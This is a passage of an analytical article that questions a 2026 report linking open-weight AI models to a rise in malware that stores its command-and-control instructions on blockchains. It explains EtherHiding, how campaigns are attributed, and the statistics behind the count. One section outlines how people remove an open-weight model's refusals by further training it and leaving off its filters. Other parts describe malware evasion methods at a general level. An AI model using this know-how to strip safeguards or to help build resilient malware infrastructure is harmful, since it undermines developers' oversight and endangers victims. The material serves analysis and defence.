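# Did open AI models drive the 2026 surge in cyberattacks that use blockchains?

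## How malware takes instructions from a blockchain

On 17 September 2026, the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis reported that attackers were storing instructions for malware on public blockchains far more often. Its report, *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops* (2026), put the increase at 440% since mid-2025, when powerful Chinese AI models that anyone can download were launched. News outlets presented AI as the cause, under headlines such as Claims Journal's *AI Fuels 440% Surge in Hackers Using Blockchains to Aid Attacks* (2026).

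### The link that defenders cut

Malware is software that an attacker plants on a device to steal from it, spy on it or control it. The attacker usually has to send it further instructions, such as which files to take, where to send them and what other programs to fetch. The channel that carries these instructions is called command and control. In the simplest design, the malware contains the address of a server that the attacker runs and contacts that server at intervals.

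Defenders who find the server's address can usually put the server out of reach. In *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains*, an analysis for the security research group Cisco Talos, Raghuprasad (2026) describes command and control as both the backbone of a malware campaign and its most fragile part, since defenders need to identify only one link to disrupt the operation. The hosting company can stop routing traffic to the server, the registrar can suspend the domain name, and a court can order a seizure. Security vendors can also add the address to blocklists that cut off infected machines in many organisations at once. Defenders sometimes take over the address and point it at their own server, which is called sinkholing. Every infected machine then contacts that server, which gives defenders a list of victims to warn.

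Attackers have tried to get around this for decades. Some malware calculates hundreds or thousands of new domain names on a schedule, and the attacker registers one of them. Defenders learned to reproduce the calculation and claim the names first. Other malware disguised its traffic as visits to a reputable website that shared a delivery network with the attacker's server, until the network operators began to check that the visible destination matched the hidden one.

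The blockchain method grew out of another of these evasions, the dead drop resolver. In espionage, a dead drop is a hiding place where one agent leaves material for another to collect, so that the two never meet. MITRE ATT&CK's *Web Service* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, uses the term for content that an attacker posts on a legitimate web service to point malware to further command-and-control servers. The malware contains the location of the post instead of a server address. The entry lists cases that used Twitter, YouTube, Google Docs and the text-sharing site Pastebin. A connection to any of these looks normal on an office network, and the attacker can edit the post whenever a server goes down. But the company that runs the service can delete the post or close the account.

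### Blockchains, writes and reads

A public blockchain is a database that many independent computers hold in identical copies. New entries are added in batches, called blocks, and each block includes a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it. *Beating the Blockchain* (Perlow, 2018) explains that this fingerprint links the blocks permanently, because altering an old entry would break the match with everything after it. Endor Labs' *The Unkillable C2* describes two consequences that matter to an attacker. Nobody can edit or delete an entry, not even the person who made it or the company that created the chain, and anyone who knows where to look can read it without a password or permission.

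Blockchain entries are transactions. Most transactions move cryptocurrency from one address to another, and the sender authorises each one with a private key and pays the network a fee. A transaction can also carry a short piece of data, or create or alter a smart contract, a small program stored on the blockchain. Endor Labs compares a smart contract to a vending machine, where someone makes a request, perhaps pays a small charge, and gets a fixed result with no human handling the request.

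An attacker can update instructions kept on a blockchain even though nobody can change what is already recorded there. *New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google's threat intelligence staff, explains that a contract's code is permanent but can include a function that lets the owner replace the data the contract holds. Trend Micro's *Smart Contracts for C&C* examined contracts that did almost nothing else. One function let the owner store a string of text, another returned the text to anyone who requested it, and a third gave the owner's address. When the owner replaces the text, the transaction that stored the old version remains in the chain's history, where anyone can inspect it.

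A write is a transaction that puts data on the blockchain. It costs a fee and stays on the public record with its date and the address that sent it. A read is a look-up that any computer holding a copy of the chain can answer without adding anything to it, so a read can be free and leave no trace there. Attackers write occasionally to change the instructions, and infected devices read often to collect them. An analyst can therefore count the changes, but usually cannot tell from the chain how many devices collected the instructions. In the campaign that Trend Micro examined, however, the attackers also used a contract to log the internet address of each newly infected victim, so some writes there recorded victims and carried no instructions.

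### A dead drop from start to finish

Chainalysis uses the term "blockchain dead drop" for malware payloads that attackers leave on a public blockchain for infected devices to collect. The payload can be program code, an instruction or a server address. In one case, in May 2026, hotels in Japan received emails posing as messages from the travel site Booking.com. Trend Micro's *TONResolver RAT Abuses TON Blockchain to Target Japan's Hotel Industry* traces the full sequence of events after a staff member clicked.

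The infection itself was conventional and did not yet involve a blockchain. One email described a guest's complaint about bed bugs and linked to supposed photographs as evidence. The link delivered a compressed file containing a shortcut disguised as a picture. Opening the shortcut ran a script that installed the malware.

The malware then used a legitimate public service to read the value stored in one particular smart contract on TON, a blockchain started by the messaging company Telegram. The value was a domain name encoded in hexadecimal, which can be decoded without a key or password. Many other attackers also encrypt the payload, so that someone browsing the chain cannot read it.

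After decoding the domain name, the malware connected to an ordinary server off the blockchain. It agreed on encryption keys with the server, sent a description of the device and its user, and then sent a signal every 20 seconds to keep the connection open. Trend Micro infers that the attackers reviewed these descriptions to choose which victims to send further commands. Any password theft or additional malware would have come through this server.

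The method's value comes from the last step. The attackers set up the contract with one domain name in it on 7 February 2026, then replaced the name on 9 February, 20 February and 2 June. Each replacement took a single write, and every infected machine that looked up the contract afterwards got the new address. When the cloud security company Netskope queried the contract later in the year, it held yet another name.

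### Variants and the origin of EtherHiding

According to Netskope, attackers most often store the payload in a smart contract, as in the hotel case. They can also put it in the note or data field of an ordinary transaction, which the malware finds by searching the recent transactions of a known address. A third method uses blockchain domain names, which work like web addresses but are listed in a blockchain's own directory, so registrars can't suspend them.

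Attackers also differ in how much they keep on the chain. Many store only a pointer to a server, while others store the entire malicious program. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed a botnet (a network of infected devices under one operator's control) that read its commands directly from contracts on the Polygon blockchain. The botnet's basic design has no command server to seize. However, the malware fetched additional files from GitHub and sent stolen information out through Telegram, both of which can remove accounts.

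These techniques all predate the AI models in question. In 2018, Perlow was mapping malware that used blockchain domain names. In *Pony's C&C servers hidden inside the Bitcoin blockchain*, Eisenkraft and Olshtein (2019) described banking malware that recovered its server addresses from Bitcoin transactions, and said they had seen similar techniques before.

The version that made the method popular dates from 2023, and the security company Guardio named it EtherHiding. Guardio's *EtherHiding* describes a gang that broke into websites built with the publishing software WordPress and covered their pages with a false demand to update the browser. Visitors who complied installed malware that stole their passwords. At first the gang kept the code for the false demand on the servers of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. After Cloudflare blocked its accounts, the gang moved the code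 to a smart contract on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain run by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It created the contract on 9 September 2023 and first stored the word "test" there, then working code. It changed the domain name in that code almost daily and had used at least 30 names by the time Guardio published.

EtherHiding originally meant hiding code in a smart contract for a hacked web page to fetch. APNIC's *Smargaft harnesses EtherHiding for stealthy C2 hosting* (2024) describes a botnet that kept its command-and-control settings in smart contracts, the first botnet its researchers had seen use the technique. A North Korea-linked group that Google labels UNC5342 began using it in February 2025. Both criminals and at least one state-linked group therefore had the method working before the middle of 2025, so the question is whether AI led attackers to use it more widely and more often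 after that.

### What the method costs and what it achieves

Storing or changing instructions on a blockchain costs attackers little. Guardio found fees of 2 to 60 US cents for creating and updating the 2023 contract. Magee and colleagues put a typical update by the group they followed at $0.25 to $1.50, and calculated that the money the attackers first loaded into a wallet would cover several hundred updates. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding*, a companion study from Google (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025), reports that UNC5342 updated one contract more than 20 times in four months at an average of $1.37 each, or roughly $30 in total. Attackers can also pay nothing by using a test network, which most blockchains have so that developers can practise with coins that have no value. The contracts in Trend Micro's study of the fake-update campaign were on a test network.

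The fee was already trivial in 2023, so falling fees can explain little of a surge that began two years later. The on-chain part also takes little work, since a contract that stores and returns one piece of text is close to a beginner's exercise. If AI models helped, they probably helped more with writing and disguising the malware, composing the lures and running several campaigns at once. A model could also explain the method to an attacker who had never handled a smart contract, which would let more attackers use it without making any single attack more advanced.

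The money buys the attacker time, because nobody can delete a contract, whereas a web company can delete a hidden web page within minutes of a complaint. Trend Micro found that the entry contract of the fake-update campaign, deployed on 26 May 2025, was still live a year later. The operators of websites for browsing a blockchain can label a contract as malicious, and they had labelled the one that Guardio studied, but visitors to the hacked sites never saw the label. Netskope adds that the malware sends its queries to the same services that ordinary cryptocurrency wallets use, so a company that blocks or flags all such traffic will catch many innocent users.

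According to Chainalysis, the danger is the durability of these campaigns, "not greater destructive power". Eric Jardine, the firm's head of research, told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that blockchains typically play no part in the initial infection, which often comes through malicious downloads or tampered software. Malware that takes its instructions from a blockchain steals the same passwords and coins as malware that takes them from a web page, but it may keep stealing them for longer.

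This method can be disrupted, although some describe it as unstoppable. Kojusner and colleagues point out that neither of the groups Google followed read the blockchain directly, which would have meant running a full copy of the chain. That is slow, expensive and conspicuous. Both groups instead used companies that query the blockchain for others, and these companies can refuse. When Google contacted the ones that UNC5342 was using, some acted quickly and several others did not respond. Attackers can also list several providers in the malware, so that it tries the next when one refuses. The off-chain server, where there is one, can still be seized, but the attacker can then switch to a new one with one more write to the blockchain.

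Blockchain records are permanent, which protects the payload but also preserves evidence. Each change to a blockchain domain name left a record that the attackers could not withdraw, and Perlow used this history to link malicious sites to one another. Such records do not stop a determined operator, though. Taniguchi (2021), in *How Did The Adversaries Abusing The Bitcoin Blockchain Evade Our Takeover*, watched attackers who used Bitcoin in this way redesign their system many times over 12 months.

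### Open-weight and hosted models

The other half of the claim concerns open-weight AI models. A language model, which writes text and computer code on request, consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer sets by training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model privately and modify it. Chainalysis and most of the press call this "open-source AI". A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet.

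Developers of both kinds usually add safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, so someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them off. Refusals that come from training are part of the model's weights and take more effort to remove, but a person who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. The developer cannot see this happening or recall the copy. Vitaly Kamluk, founder of the cybersecurity consultancy TitanHex, told Bloomberg that running a model independently gives malicious developers more control over it and more privacy.

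Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can look for signs of abuse and close the account. Claims Journal names OpenAI and Google as companies able to do this. The control is imperfect because a provider can miss the abuse, a user can disguise the purpose of a request, and someone who loses one account may open another. Still, like the seizure of a domain name, it relies on a company that can act. Open weights let people use a model without going through such a company, much as a blockchain lets them store instructions without one.

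Chainalysis goes further and describes the Chinese models as placing no restrictions on generating malicious code. Researchers can test that claim on the models as released. Separately, users can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model. Neither point proves that the people writing to the blockchain used such a model. Each write records an address, a time, a fee and some data, none of which identifies the tool that produced the data. The provider of a hosted model may have logs of an attacker's activity, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no such logs with anyone. The use of open-weight models, the kind blamed for the surge, is therefore the hardest to document.

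## What Chainalysis counted to reach 440%

Chainalysis counted about two malicious writes to blockchains a day before mid-2025 and about 11 a day afterwards, according to Bloomberg's story in Claims Journal. The firm has identified more than 15 campaigns that use the method. It tracks this activity on five major blockchains and across more than ten named malware families (groups of programs that share code), according to *체이널리시스, 북한·이란 악성코드 블록체인에 숨긴 “데드드롭” 440% 급증 경고* (채, 2026), a summary for the South Korean news site Wikitree.

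### What one write stands for

A write is a much narrower unit than an attack. Infected devices normally only read from the blockchain, so the count tracks the operators' activity. Each write adds one to the total, whether it redirects a hundred thousand machines or no machine ever reads it.

Attacks can continue without new writes. In the campaign against Japanese hotels, the attackers did not change their contract between 20 February and 2 June 2026, so it added nothing to the count for May, when hotel staff were receiving the emails.

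Successful defence can also raise the count, because attackers may respond to each server shutdown with another write. If defenders shut down servers twice as fast, attackers might write twice as often while infecting the same number of people, or fewer.

Much of the coverage described a rise in writes as a rise in attacks, starting with Chainalysis's own headline, which announced a "5.2x surge" in "blockchain-assisted cyberattacks". *Blockchain-assisted cyberattacks surge fivefold, driven by Iranian and North Korean state actors* (Uko, 2026), on the technology site Tom's Hardware, used nearly the same words. *AI is helping hackers hide malware instructions on blockchains* (Udinmwen, 2026) ran on TechRadar with an alternative headline that put "these attacks" up 440%. The Claims Journal headline refers to a 440% surge in hackers using blockchains, which a reader could take to mean that the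 number of hackers using them had grown more than fivefold. The number of attackers may well have grown, but a count of writes can't show whether it did.

Bloomberg's story also cites a count of incidents by TRM Labs, another blockchain analytics firm, which found that crypto hacks rose roughly 150% to 207 in the first half of 2026. That implies about 83 in the comparison period. Eleven writes a day over the same six months would total about 2,000, but there is no rate for converting writes into hacks.

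### From two a day to 11

A 440% rise means 5.4 times as many writes, because the increase is added to the original amount. 채 gives more precise daily averages of 2.06 and 11.1 writes. The second is 5.39 times the first, a rise of 439%, which rounds to the published figure. Over a full year, the earlier rate would produce about 750 writes and the later one about 4,050.

The other published figure, 420%, comes from the "5.2x" in the firm's headline, which compares the recent level with the level 12 months earlier. A level 5.2 times as high is a rise of 420%. The news site BlockchainReporter reported a rise of 420% over the past year and 440% since attackers began using open Chinese AI models to produce malware. Outlets that worked from the headline wrote of a fivefold surge, and those that worked from the report's summary wrote 440%. Both are fair, but readers may take "5.2x surge" to mean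 that the number rose by 5.2 times its original size, which would be 520%.

The 420% and 440% figures are so close that they probably describe nearly the same comparison. If both end at 11.1 writes a day, the starting rates would be about 2.13 and 2.06 a day, respectively.

### When the rise happened

Chainalysis measures the 440% rise from the middle of 2025, and the cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph gives the starting month as July. Bloomberg reports that the whole rise happened "in less than a year", but Chainalysis published on 17 September 2026, more than 14 months after the start of July 2025. These dates are consistent only if the data end well before publication, or if the count reached its new level early and Bloomberg is referring to that point.

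The period could plausibly have ended in June 2026, since the latest quarter with a reported figure from the firm is the second quarter of 2026. If it began a few weeks into July 2025, it would have lasted slightly less than a year. This would also explain why the two percentages nearly agree, since "a year earlier" and "mid-2025" would be almost the same date.

The exact period matters because 11 writes a day is an average, and different trends could produce it. Writes could have jumped to 11 a day in July 2025 and stayed there, climbed steadily from two a day to 20, or surged for a few weeks and then declined. If they climbed steadily, attackers would have been writing nearly twice as often as the average by the end of the period.

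### The choice of baseline

Because the early rate is so low, a small change in it has a large effect on the percentage increase. If the early rate were one write a day higher, the rise would be about 260% instead of 440%.

The baseline's start date could easily make that much difference. Attackers had been using blockchains in this way since at least 2013, when, according to 채, a botnet called Necurs kept domain names on the Namecoin blockchain. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers made one write a day throughout 2024, four a day in the first half of 2025, and 11 a day afterwards. The rise could accurately be reported as 450%, against the average of two a day over the first 18 months, or as 175%, against the average of four a day in the first half of 2025.

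Early 2025 may have been busier than the years before it, because UNC5342 joined the fake-update gang in using the technique that February. Any writes the two groups made before the middle of 2025 belong in the baseline.

A year-over-year comparison usually sets a recent period against the same period one year before, so it leaves out the quiet early years. If Chainalysis calculated the 420% figure this way, the rate in the year before mid-2025 was already about as low as the baseline, so the long baseline doesn't explain why the rise looks so large.

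The two averages show that activity was higher in the later period, but not that it changed suddenly between the periods. Steady growth produces a large before-and-after rise wherever the dividing line falls. If activity grows by 15% every month, each 12-month total is about 5.4 times the one before it. Dividing such a series in January 2025 or October 2025 would give the same ratio as dividing it in July.

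### Finding writes that were already there

Chainalysis can count only the writes it recognises. A malicious payload sits among ordinary transactions and may be encrypted, so analysts often need a lead from outside the blockchain. For example, the malware-analysis company VMRay and the analytics firm Iknaio started from a malware sample that used BNB Smart Chain, then traced the related cryptocurrency payments across several other networks.

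One discovery often leads to more. VMRay's *Threat intelligence insights pivoting off the blockchain* describes ZigCryptoStealer, malware that reads its server's address from a smart contract. When the researchers examined a new version, they recognised the server address from March, when they had seen it in other contracts by the same creator and predicted that the attackers would use it. They then extended their search to other blockchains.

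Crystal Intelligence, a competitor of Chainalysis, started from the wallets instead. Its analysts identified addresses that had paid the fees for malware transactions on four blockchains, then traced where the money came from. Nick Smart, the company's chief intelligence officer, says this revealed connections that standard methods do not show. This kind of tracing can raise a count of writes by finding existing ones, even if attackers have made no new ones.

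Every transaction keeps its date, so an analyst who discovers a wallet in 2026 can assign its 2024 writes to 2024. Newly found writes therefore do not automatically inflate the recent figure. Some bias toward recent activity probably remains, because researchers who start from malware in circulation are more likely to find current campaigns than old ones. A campaign that ended in 2024 before anyone examined it may never be counted. Another bias lowers the recent figure, because researchers have had the least time to find the newest campaigns.

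*Ghost Clusters*, a study presented at an event of the computing association USENIX, gives an idea of how much Chainalysis's coverage can vary. It tested the firm's data on three illicit services, checking which addresses the firm had linked to each service, how money flowed between them and what role each address played. False positives were below 0.5%. The data gave a reliable lower bound for each service, but accuracy ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, and coverage changed over time. When the researchers added a second provider's data, they found that results for one company did not readily generalise to another.

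The study did not test dead drops, so its percentages may not apply to them. If the firm's work on dead drops is similar, most of the writes it labels malicious are malicious, and the true total is higher than its count. The study also allows a rough estimate of how much of the increase could come from better detection. If coverage had jumped in mid-2025 from the lowest of those values to the highest, an extreme case, the count would have risen 3.9-fold with no change in what attackers did, which is still less than the 5.4-fold increase in the firm's count.

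A count can also rise when attackers move from a network it excludes to one it includes. An earlier version of ZigCryptoStealer used a contract on BNB Smart Chain's test network, and a newer version used the main network. VMRay notes that the technique stayed the same. In a count restricted to main networks, the move would look like new activity.

### Operators who update often

Chainalysis counted writes, so one operator who changes instructions often can add more to the count than dozens who rarely do. For example, an operator might keep the same instruction on three blockchains, in case the malware can't reach one of them, and change it every eight hours. That makes nine writes a day. Added to the earlier two, they bring the total to 11, which would account for the whole reported rise. At the $0.25 to $1.50 per update that Google's researchers reported, a simple scheduled program could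 do this for $2.25 to $13.50 a day without infecting any more devices.

The example is hypothetical, but attackers do spread their instructions over several chains and contracts. According to 채, UNC5342's malware checks the Tron blockchain first and, if that fails, the Aptos blockchain. Both lead to a payload on BNB Smart Chain. The same article describes a malware rental service in which one wallet manages several contracts, with separate contracts for different customers or campaigns. An operator who changed all of them on the same afternoon would add one write for each contract.

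The campaigns whose update histories researchers have published differ greatly in how often they write. The table compares three of them with the imaginary operator and shows how many of each would account for a rise of nine writes a day.

| Source of the writes | Writes | Average per day | Number needed to add nine a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese hotel campaign, 2026 (Trend Micro) | 4 from 7 February to 2 June | 0.03 | about 260 |
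| One UNC5342 contract (Google) | more than 20 in four months | 0.17 | about 54 |
| Fake browser updates, 2023 (Guardio) | almost one a day | about 1 | about 9 |
| Imaginary operator on three chains | one every eight hours on each chain | 9 | 1 |

The rise could therefore reflect hundreds of new campaigns or a single busy one. The number of identified campaigns narrows the range a little. If all 15 were active at once and together made 11.1 writes a day, each would average about 0.7 a day, which is closer to the fake-update gang's pace than to the hotel campaign's. But two or three of them could still have made most of the writes.

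This also limits the figure's value as statistical evidence. Writes by the same operator are not independent, so the effective sample is closer to the number of campaigns than to the several thousand writes. Chance alone could hardly explain a fivefold difference if the writes were independent, but here a single operator who writes often can shift the total sharply by starting or stopping.

Counting the distinct operators active each month would be a better test of whether the method is spreading. Netskope's *Blockchain dead drop resolvers explained* covers eight unrelated malware families that use the technique on TON, Solana and chains that run Ethereum-style contracts. One case is from August 2026, when attackers tampered with packages on npm, a public library of reusable JavaScript code. The article is a primer for defenders and not a census, so it cannot confirm a growth rate. But the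 existence of eight unrelated families makes it unlikely that one or two groups are responsible for the activity Chainalysis sees.

### What the firm did not track, and what it sells

Bloomberg reports that Chainalysis has not tracked how many of the attacks succeeded or how much money victims lost. Losses could have stayed flat while writes rose fivefold, if the operators were mostly replacing servers that defenders had shut down, or risen faster than the writes, if each dead drop came to serve more infected machines.

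The firm also has a commercial interest in the finding. It sells blockchain intelligence to police forces, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and national security agencies, and it markets a data service for "proactive threat intelligence and alerting". In the report, it argues that traditional threat-intelligence platforms can miss activity on blockchains, which leaves a "visibility gap that blockchain intelligence can help close". A steep rise in that activity makes blockchain intelligence look more necessary. The companies that provide the outside comparisons have similar interests. Netskope's primer, for example, ends by describing how Netskope detects the technique.

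This is a good reason to be wary of the framing, especially the headline's step from writes to cyberattacks, but a weaker reason to doubt the count, because the transactions are public. Anyone with a list of the wallets and contracts could recount the writes, sort them by operator and date, and check how much of the rise remains without the busiest operator.

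## Who was writing to the blockchains

Chainalysis sorted part of its count by operator and attributed most of the recent activity to groups working for governments. As of the second quarter of 2026, groups linked to North Korea and Iran accounted for about two-thirds of the new activity each quarter, and state-linked groups accounted for about half of everything the firm had tracked. In early 2024 the state share was negligible. The state share can be higher in recent quarters than in the running total because older criminal campaigns still make up much of that total.

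The firm's chart covers only the writes it could attribute, so the state share of all malicious writes could be higher or lower. For example, if analysts could attribute 60% of the writes, and two-thirds of those to states, then states would be responsible for between 40% and 80% of all writes, depending on who made the rest. The true share may be towards the lower end of such a range, because several companies investigate North Korean hackers full time, while a small criminal crew can go unidentified for years.

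If the shares are accurate, states drove most of the rise but not all. States made two-thirds of the 11.1 writes a day, or 7.4, and criminals made the other 3.7. Even if criminals had made all of the earlier 2.06 writes a day, their activity would have grown by about 80%. If the state share was one half, that growth would have been about 170%.

### UNC5342 and its three blockchains

UNC5342 steals from software developers, particularly those who work with cryptocurrency. Its members pose as recruiters on LinkedIn and job boards, sometimes for invented companies such as BlockNovas LLC and Angeloper Agency. Candidates who reach the technical interview download a coding exercise containing malware that searches for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. On the most valuable victims' machines, it also installs a backdoor that gives the attackers lasting remote control. Kojusner and colleagues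 say the group began using blockchains in February 2025 and was the first state-backed group that Google had seen do so. They also connect its contract to a June 2025 attack that tampered with the npm packages React Native Aria and GlueStack.

In the version Google described, the malware read a contract on BNB Smart Chain and then fetched more code from ordinary Ethereum transactions. Google's analysts found the use of two chains unusual and suggested that separate North Korean teams might be running different parts of the operation.

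In the three-chain version, the malware tries Tron first and then Aptos. The transactions on both chains contain only a pointer, the identifier of a BNB Smart Chain transaction that holds the malicious program in disguised form. *Cross-Chain TxDataHiding Crypto Heist*, from the ransomware intelligence-sharing community Ransom-ISAC, describes the first chain as an index to the second. The attackers cannot edit a program stored this way, so they post a new one and redirect the pointers, which can take up to three writes. According to 채, Chainalysis says defenders would have to act on all three chains at once to disable the operation.

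Ransom-ISAC joined the investigation in September 2025, after Crystal Intelligence asked for help with an attempted theft that had used a private code repository. Smart and Sovershennyi (2025), in *Cross-Chain TxDataHiding Crypto Heist*, started from two Tron addresses that the malware read. They traced the wallet that had funded the fees for both and found a third address with more pointers. All 52 pointers they found led to the same BNB Smart Chain address. Kojusner and colleagues had already listed that address as the owner of UNC5342's contract, which firmly links the Tron pointers to the group.

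The evidence linking the campaign to North Korea is partly financial. Crystal Intelligence's *How we proved North Korea’s blockchain malware campaign* (2025) traces the fee money back to wallets involved in known North Korean thefts, including the theft from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft to date. The trail also includes three services North Korean launderers are known to use. Someone opened one of the wallets from an internet address in Vladivostok belonging to TransTeleCom, a Russian company that has provided North Korea with internet access since 2017.

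Crystal Intelligence calls the financial links a "smoking gun", but the technical report makes a more cautious claim. It describes money that passed through several bridges, which are services for moving coins between blockchains, before reaching addresses connected with the thefts. The Vladivostok address came from unnamed "collateral sources", and many people in that city have no connection to North Korea. But Google had already attributed the group to North Korea, and the group's fake job interviews match a campaign that other security companies also attribute to that country. The attribution is about as strong as it could be without an arrest or a confession.

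The transactions also show when the group worked. Smart and Sovershennyi date its first malicious payload to 7 February 2025 and find that most of the pointer activity began in early June. The writes fell on weekdays and appear to follow a standard working week, which suggests that people in an office posted the updates, rather than a program running around the clock. Between 12 June and 21 November, the stored programs directed infected machines to seven server addresses. The three oldest appeared less often after Ransom-ISAC published the first two parts of its investigation.

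Fifty-two pointers over roughly six months is about one every three and a half days. Even if each had a copy on Aptos and a new payload on BNB Smart Chain, the group would have made less than one write a day. The state share implies 7.4 a day, so either UNC5342 became much busier in 2026, it had many more addresses than this investigation found, or other state operations were writing far more.

### A famous Bitcoin address and a suspected Iranian group

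The other state operation that Chainalysis describes uses Bitcoin. The company says a group with suspected links to Iran's intelligence ministry sent payments to a well-known address associated with Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. The transactions contained directions to the group's command-and-control servers. Whoever holds the address has no part in the scheme. The address is a fixed place where infected devices can always look for the directions.

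UNC5342 did something similar on Ethereum, where it attached data to payments sent to a "burn" address, which people use to put coins permanently out of reach. It did not matter who received the payments there either, but the malware found the data by searching the history of the sender, an address that the group controlled. In the Bitcoin version, the malware finds the data through the recipient's address instead. Anyone can send a payment there, so the malware needs some way to tell the attackers' payments from everyone else's.

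The evidence that Iran was responsible is weaker than the evidence against North Korea. 채 presents the link to the ministry as a suspicion and does not describe a trail of funds to earlier operations. The choice of address doesn't support the link, since anyone can use that address. To confirm it, an analyst would have to trace the wallets that sent the payments, or find the malware on victims whom Iranian intelligence had a reason to target. If the attribution is wrong, some of the writes counted in the state share were made by someone else.

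### Criminal campaigns before and after mid-2025

The fake-update gang that made the method popular in 2023 is the group Google calls UNC5142. Magee and colleagues followed it from late 2023 and found about 14,000 web pages carrying its code by June 2025. The gang used a single contract in May 2024 and switched to a set of three that November. The first directed visitors' browsers to the current version, the second examined their computers, and the third stored the web addresses and decryption keys that changed most often. This arrangement copied a legitimate design that programmers use to make contracts upgradable. The gang updated its main set of contracts about monthly, and sometimes every two weeks, until the end of May 2025.

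The gang's last known write was on 23 July 2025, and Google saw no activity from it after that month. Magee and colleagues say it may have paused or changed its methods. The gang was one of the best-known users of the technique, and its known writes stopped just as the period of higher activity was beginning, so other operators had to replace them before the total could rise.

Some were Russian-speaking criminals, whom Chainalysis found renting out malware that gets its instructions from smart contracts on Polygon. The firm reportedly connected the service's addresses to fraudulent tokens and to clipboard hijacking, in which malware replaces a cryptocurrency address the victim has copied with the thief's. Small groups with little technical ability can rent the kind of infrastructure that once took a state-backed team to build.

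Netskope describes several more campaigns, including GlassWorm, a self-spreading program that infected a marketplace for code-editor extensions. GlassWorm finds the address of its server in the memo field of Solana transactions. Another, DeadLock, is ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. It gets the address of a relay for Session, an encrypted messaging service, from a Polygon contract. The attackers change that address occasionally.

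In August 2026, the ChainDrop attack compromised more than 440 npm packages. (The resemblance to the 440% rise in writes is a coincidence.) The malware could try three different services to look up a domain name in an Ethereum contract, and it sent the stolen data to that domain. The attackers have since emptied the contract, which remains on the chain. An attack on this scale needs perhaps two or three writes, to create the contract, store the domain name and clear it. ChainDrop probably came too late to be included in the 440% figure, if the count ended in June.

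### Following operators through the permanent record

Attackers cannot delete what they have written to a blockchain. According to Chainalysis, as reported by Claims Journal, this record lets investigators map an operator's infrastructure and connect campaigns that would otherwise look unrelated. Investigators can also recover earlier versions of the malware, in order and with dates, whereas an ordinary server may hold only the latest version, or nothing, by the time they examine it.

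Google used this record to decide whether two sets of contracts belonged to one gang. The contracts' compiled code was identical when they were created, but this alone was not conclusive because anyone can copy code from a public blockchain. The main wallets behind both sets had also received money from the same intermediary account at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. On 18 February 2025, someone created the whole second set and added money to the first set's wallet. On 3 March, both wallets made updates. Magee and colleagues base their conclusion on the combination of code, money and timing. They warn against relying on a busy exchange account by itself, since thousands of unrelated customers may receive money from it.

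Smart and Sovershennyi recovered the history of UNC5342's malware in much the same way. To date the seven server addresses, they decoded the program in every transaction from the group's BNB Smart Chain wallet that carried more than 10,000 characters of data, and noted the address in each. They also traced the funding back through several chains to a withdrawal from an exchange in 2021. Some of the wallets had been dormant for years before the group used them. Crystal Intelligence reads this as evidence of planning over several years, though the group might equally have reused wallets it had opened for another purpose.

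Public blockchain records can still be hard to interpret. In transactions connected with the group's infrastructure, the investigators found a chest X-ray, a sample medical report, a fake legal document and the message "Hello my name is Charlie". Crystal Intelligence concludes that the attackers were testing what blockchains would store. According to the technical report, testing is likely, but the files might also be deliberate misdirection or belong to a hacking competition. Other data is encrypted, and the investigators did not have the key. Analysts who count writes to blockchains have to decide whether any of this data is malicious.

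### AI in the investigators' reports

None of the investigations into these campaigns reports that the attackers used AI for any task. The table sets out what each source contains.

| Campaign | Known period of blockchain use | Attackers' use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| UNC5142 | September 2023 to 23 July 2025 | Magee and colleagues report none |
| UNC5342 | 7 February 2025 to at least November 2025 | Kojusner and colleagues and Smart and Sovershennyi report none |
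| Suspected Iranian operation | No dates given | 채 reports none specific to it |
| Polygon rental service | No dates given | 채 reports none specific to it |
| GlassWorm and DeadLock | No dates given | Netskope reports none |
| ChainDrop | August 2026 | Netskope reports none |

The absence of reported AI use is only weak evidence that the attackers worked without it. Investigators learned about these campaigns from malware samples, hacked websites and wallets, which rarely show what tools the attackers had on their own computers. Attackers also scramble their code before releasing it, which removes the comments and descriptive names that might suggest a language model wrote it. The detailed reports on UNC5142 and UNC5342 date from late 2025, so they cover the beginning of the surge far better than its presumed peak.

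Some of these attackers used AI as bait. Trend Micro, which calls UNC5342 Void Dokkaebi, reports that the group's fake recruiters claim to represent AI and cryptocurrency firms. Netskope found TroyDen, another malware family that uses blockchains, spreading through fake AI tools. One of UNC5142's lure pages had "ai" in its web address. Attackers know the public is interested in AI, but they can make a fake AI tool without using AI.

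Amazon made the most direct claim about North Korean hackers, blaming a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source software, as Udinmwen (2026) reported on 3 August in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*. Amazon found that generative AI "is already changing what malicious software packages look like", and that attackers were beginning to probe AI-based coding systems. The attackers' task is therefore to make a malicious package resemble the trusted software that developers download every week.

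The finding is relevant because UNC5342 also reaches its victims through npm packages, but it concerns a different group. TechRadar labels that group Sapphire Sleet, BlueNoroff and Stardust Chollima. The Hacker News' *North Korean Hackers Use EtherHiding to Hide Malware Inside Blockchain Smart Contracts* lists seven other security companies' names for UNC5342, and none of TechRadar's labels is on the list. CrowdStrike, for example, calls UNC5342 Famous Chollima. The disguised package is also used earlier in the attack, to get malware onto a developer's machine. A group could use AI for that step and still write all its blockchain transactions by hand. And "generative AI" covers hosted models as well as open-weight ones, so the finding does not support a claim about open models in particular.

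### Experienced teams and the skill barrier

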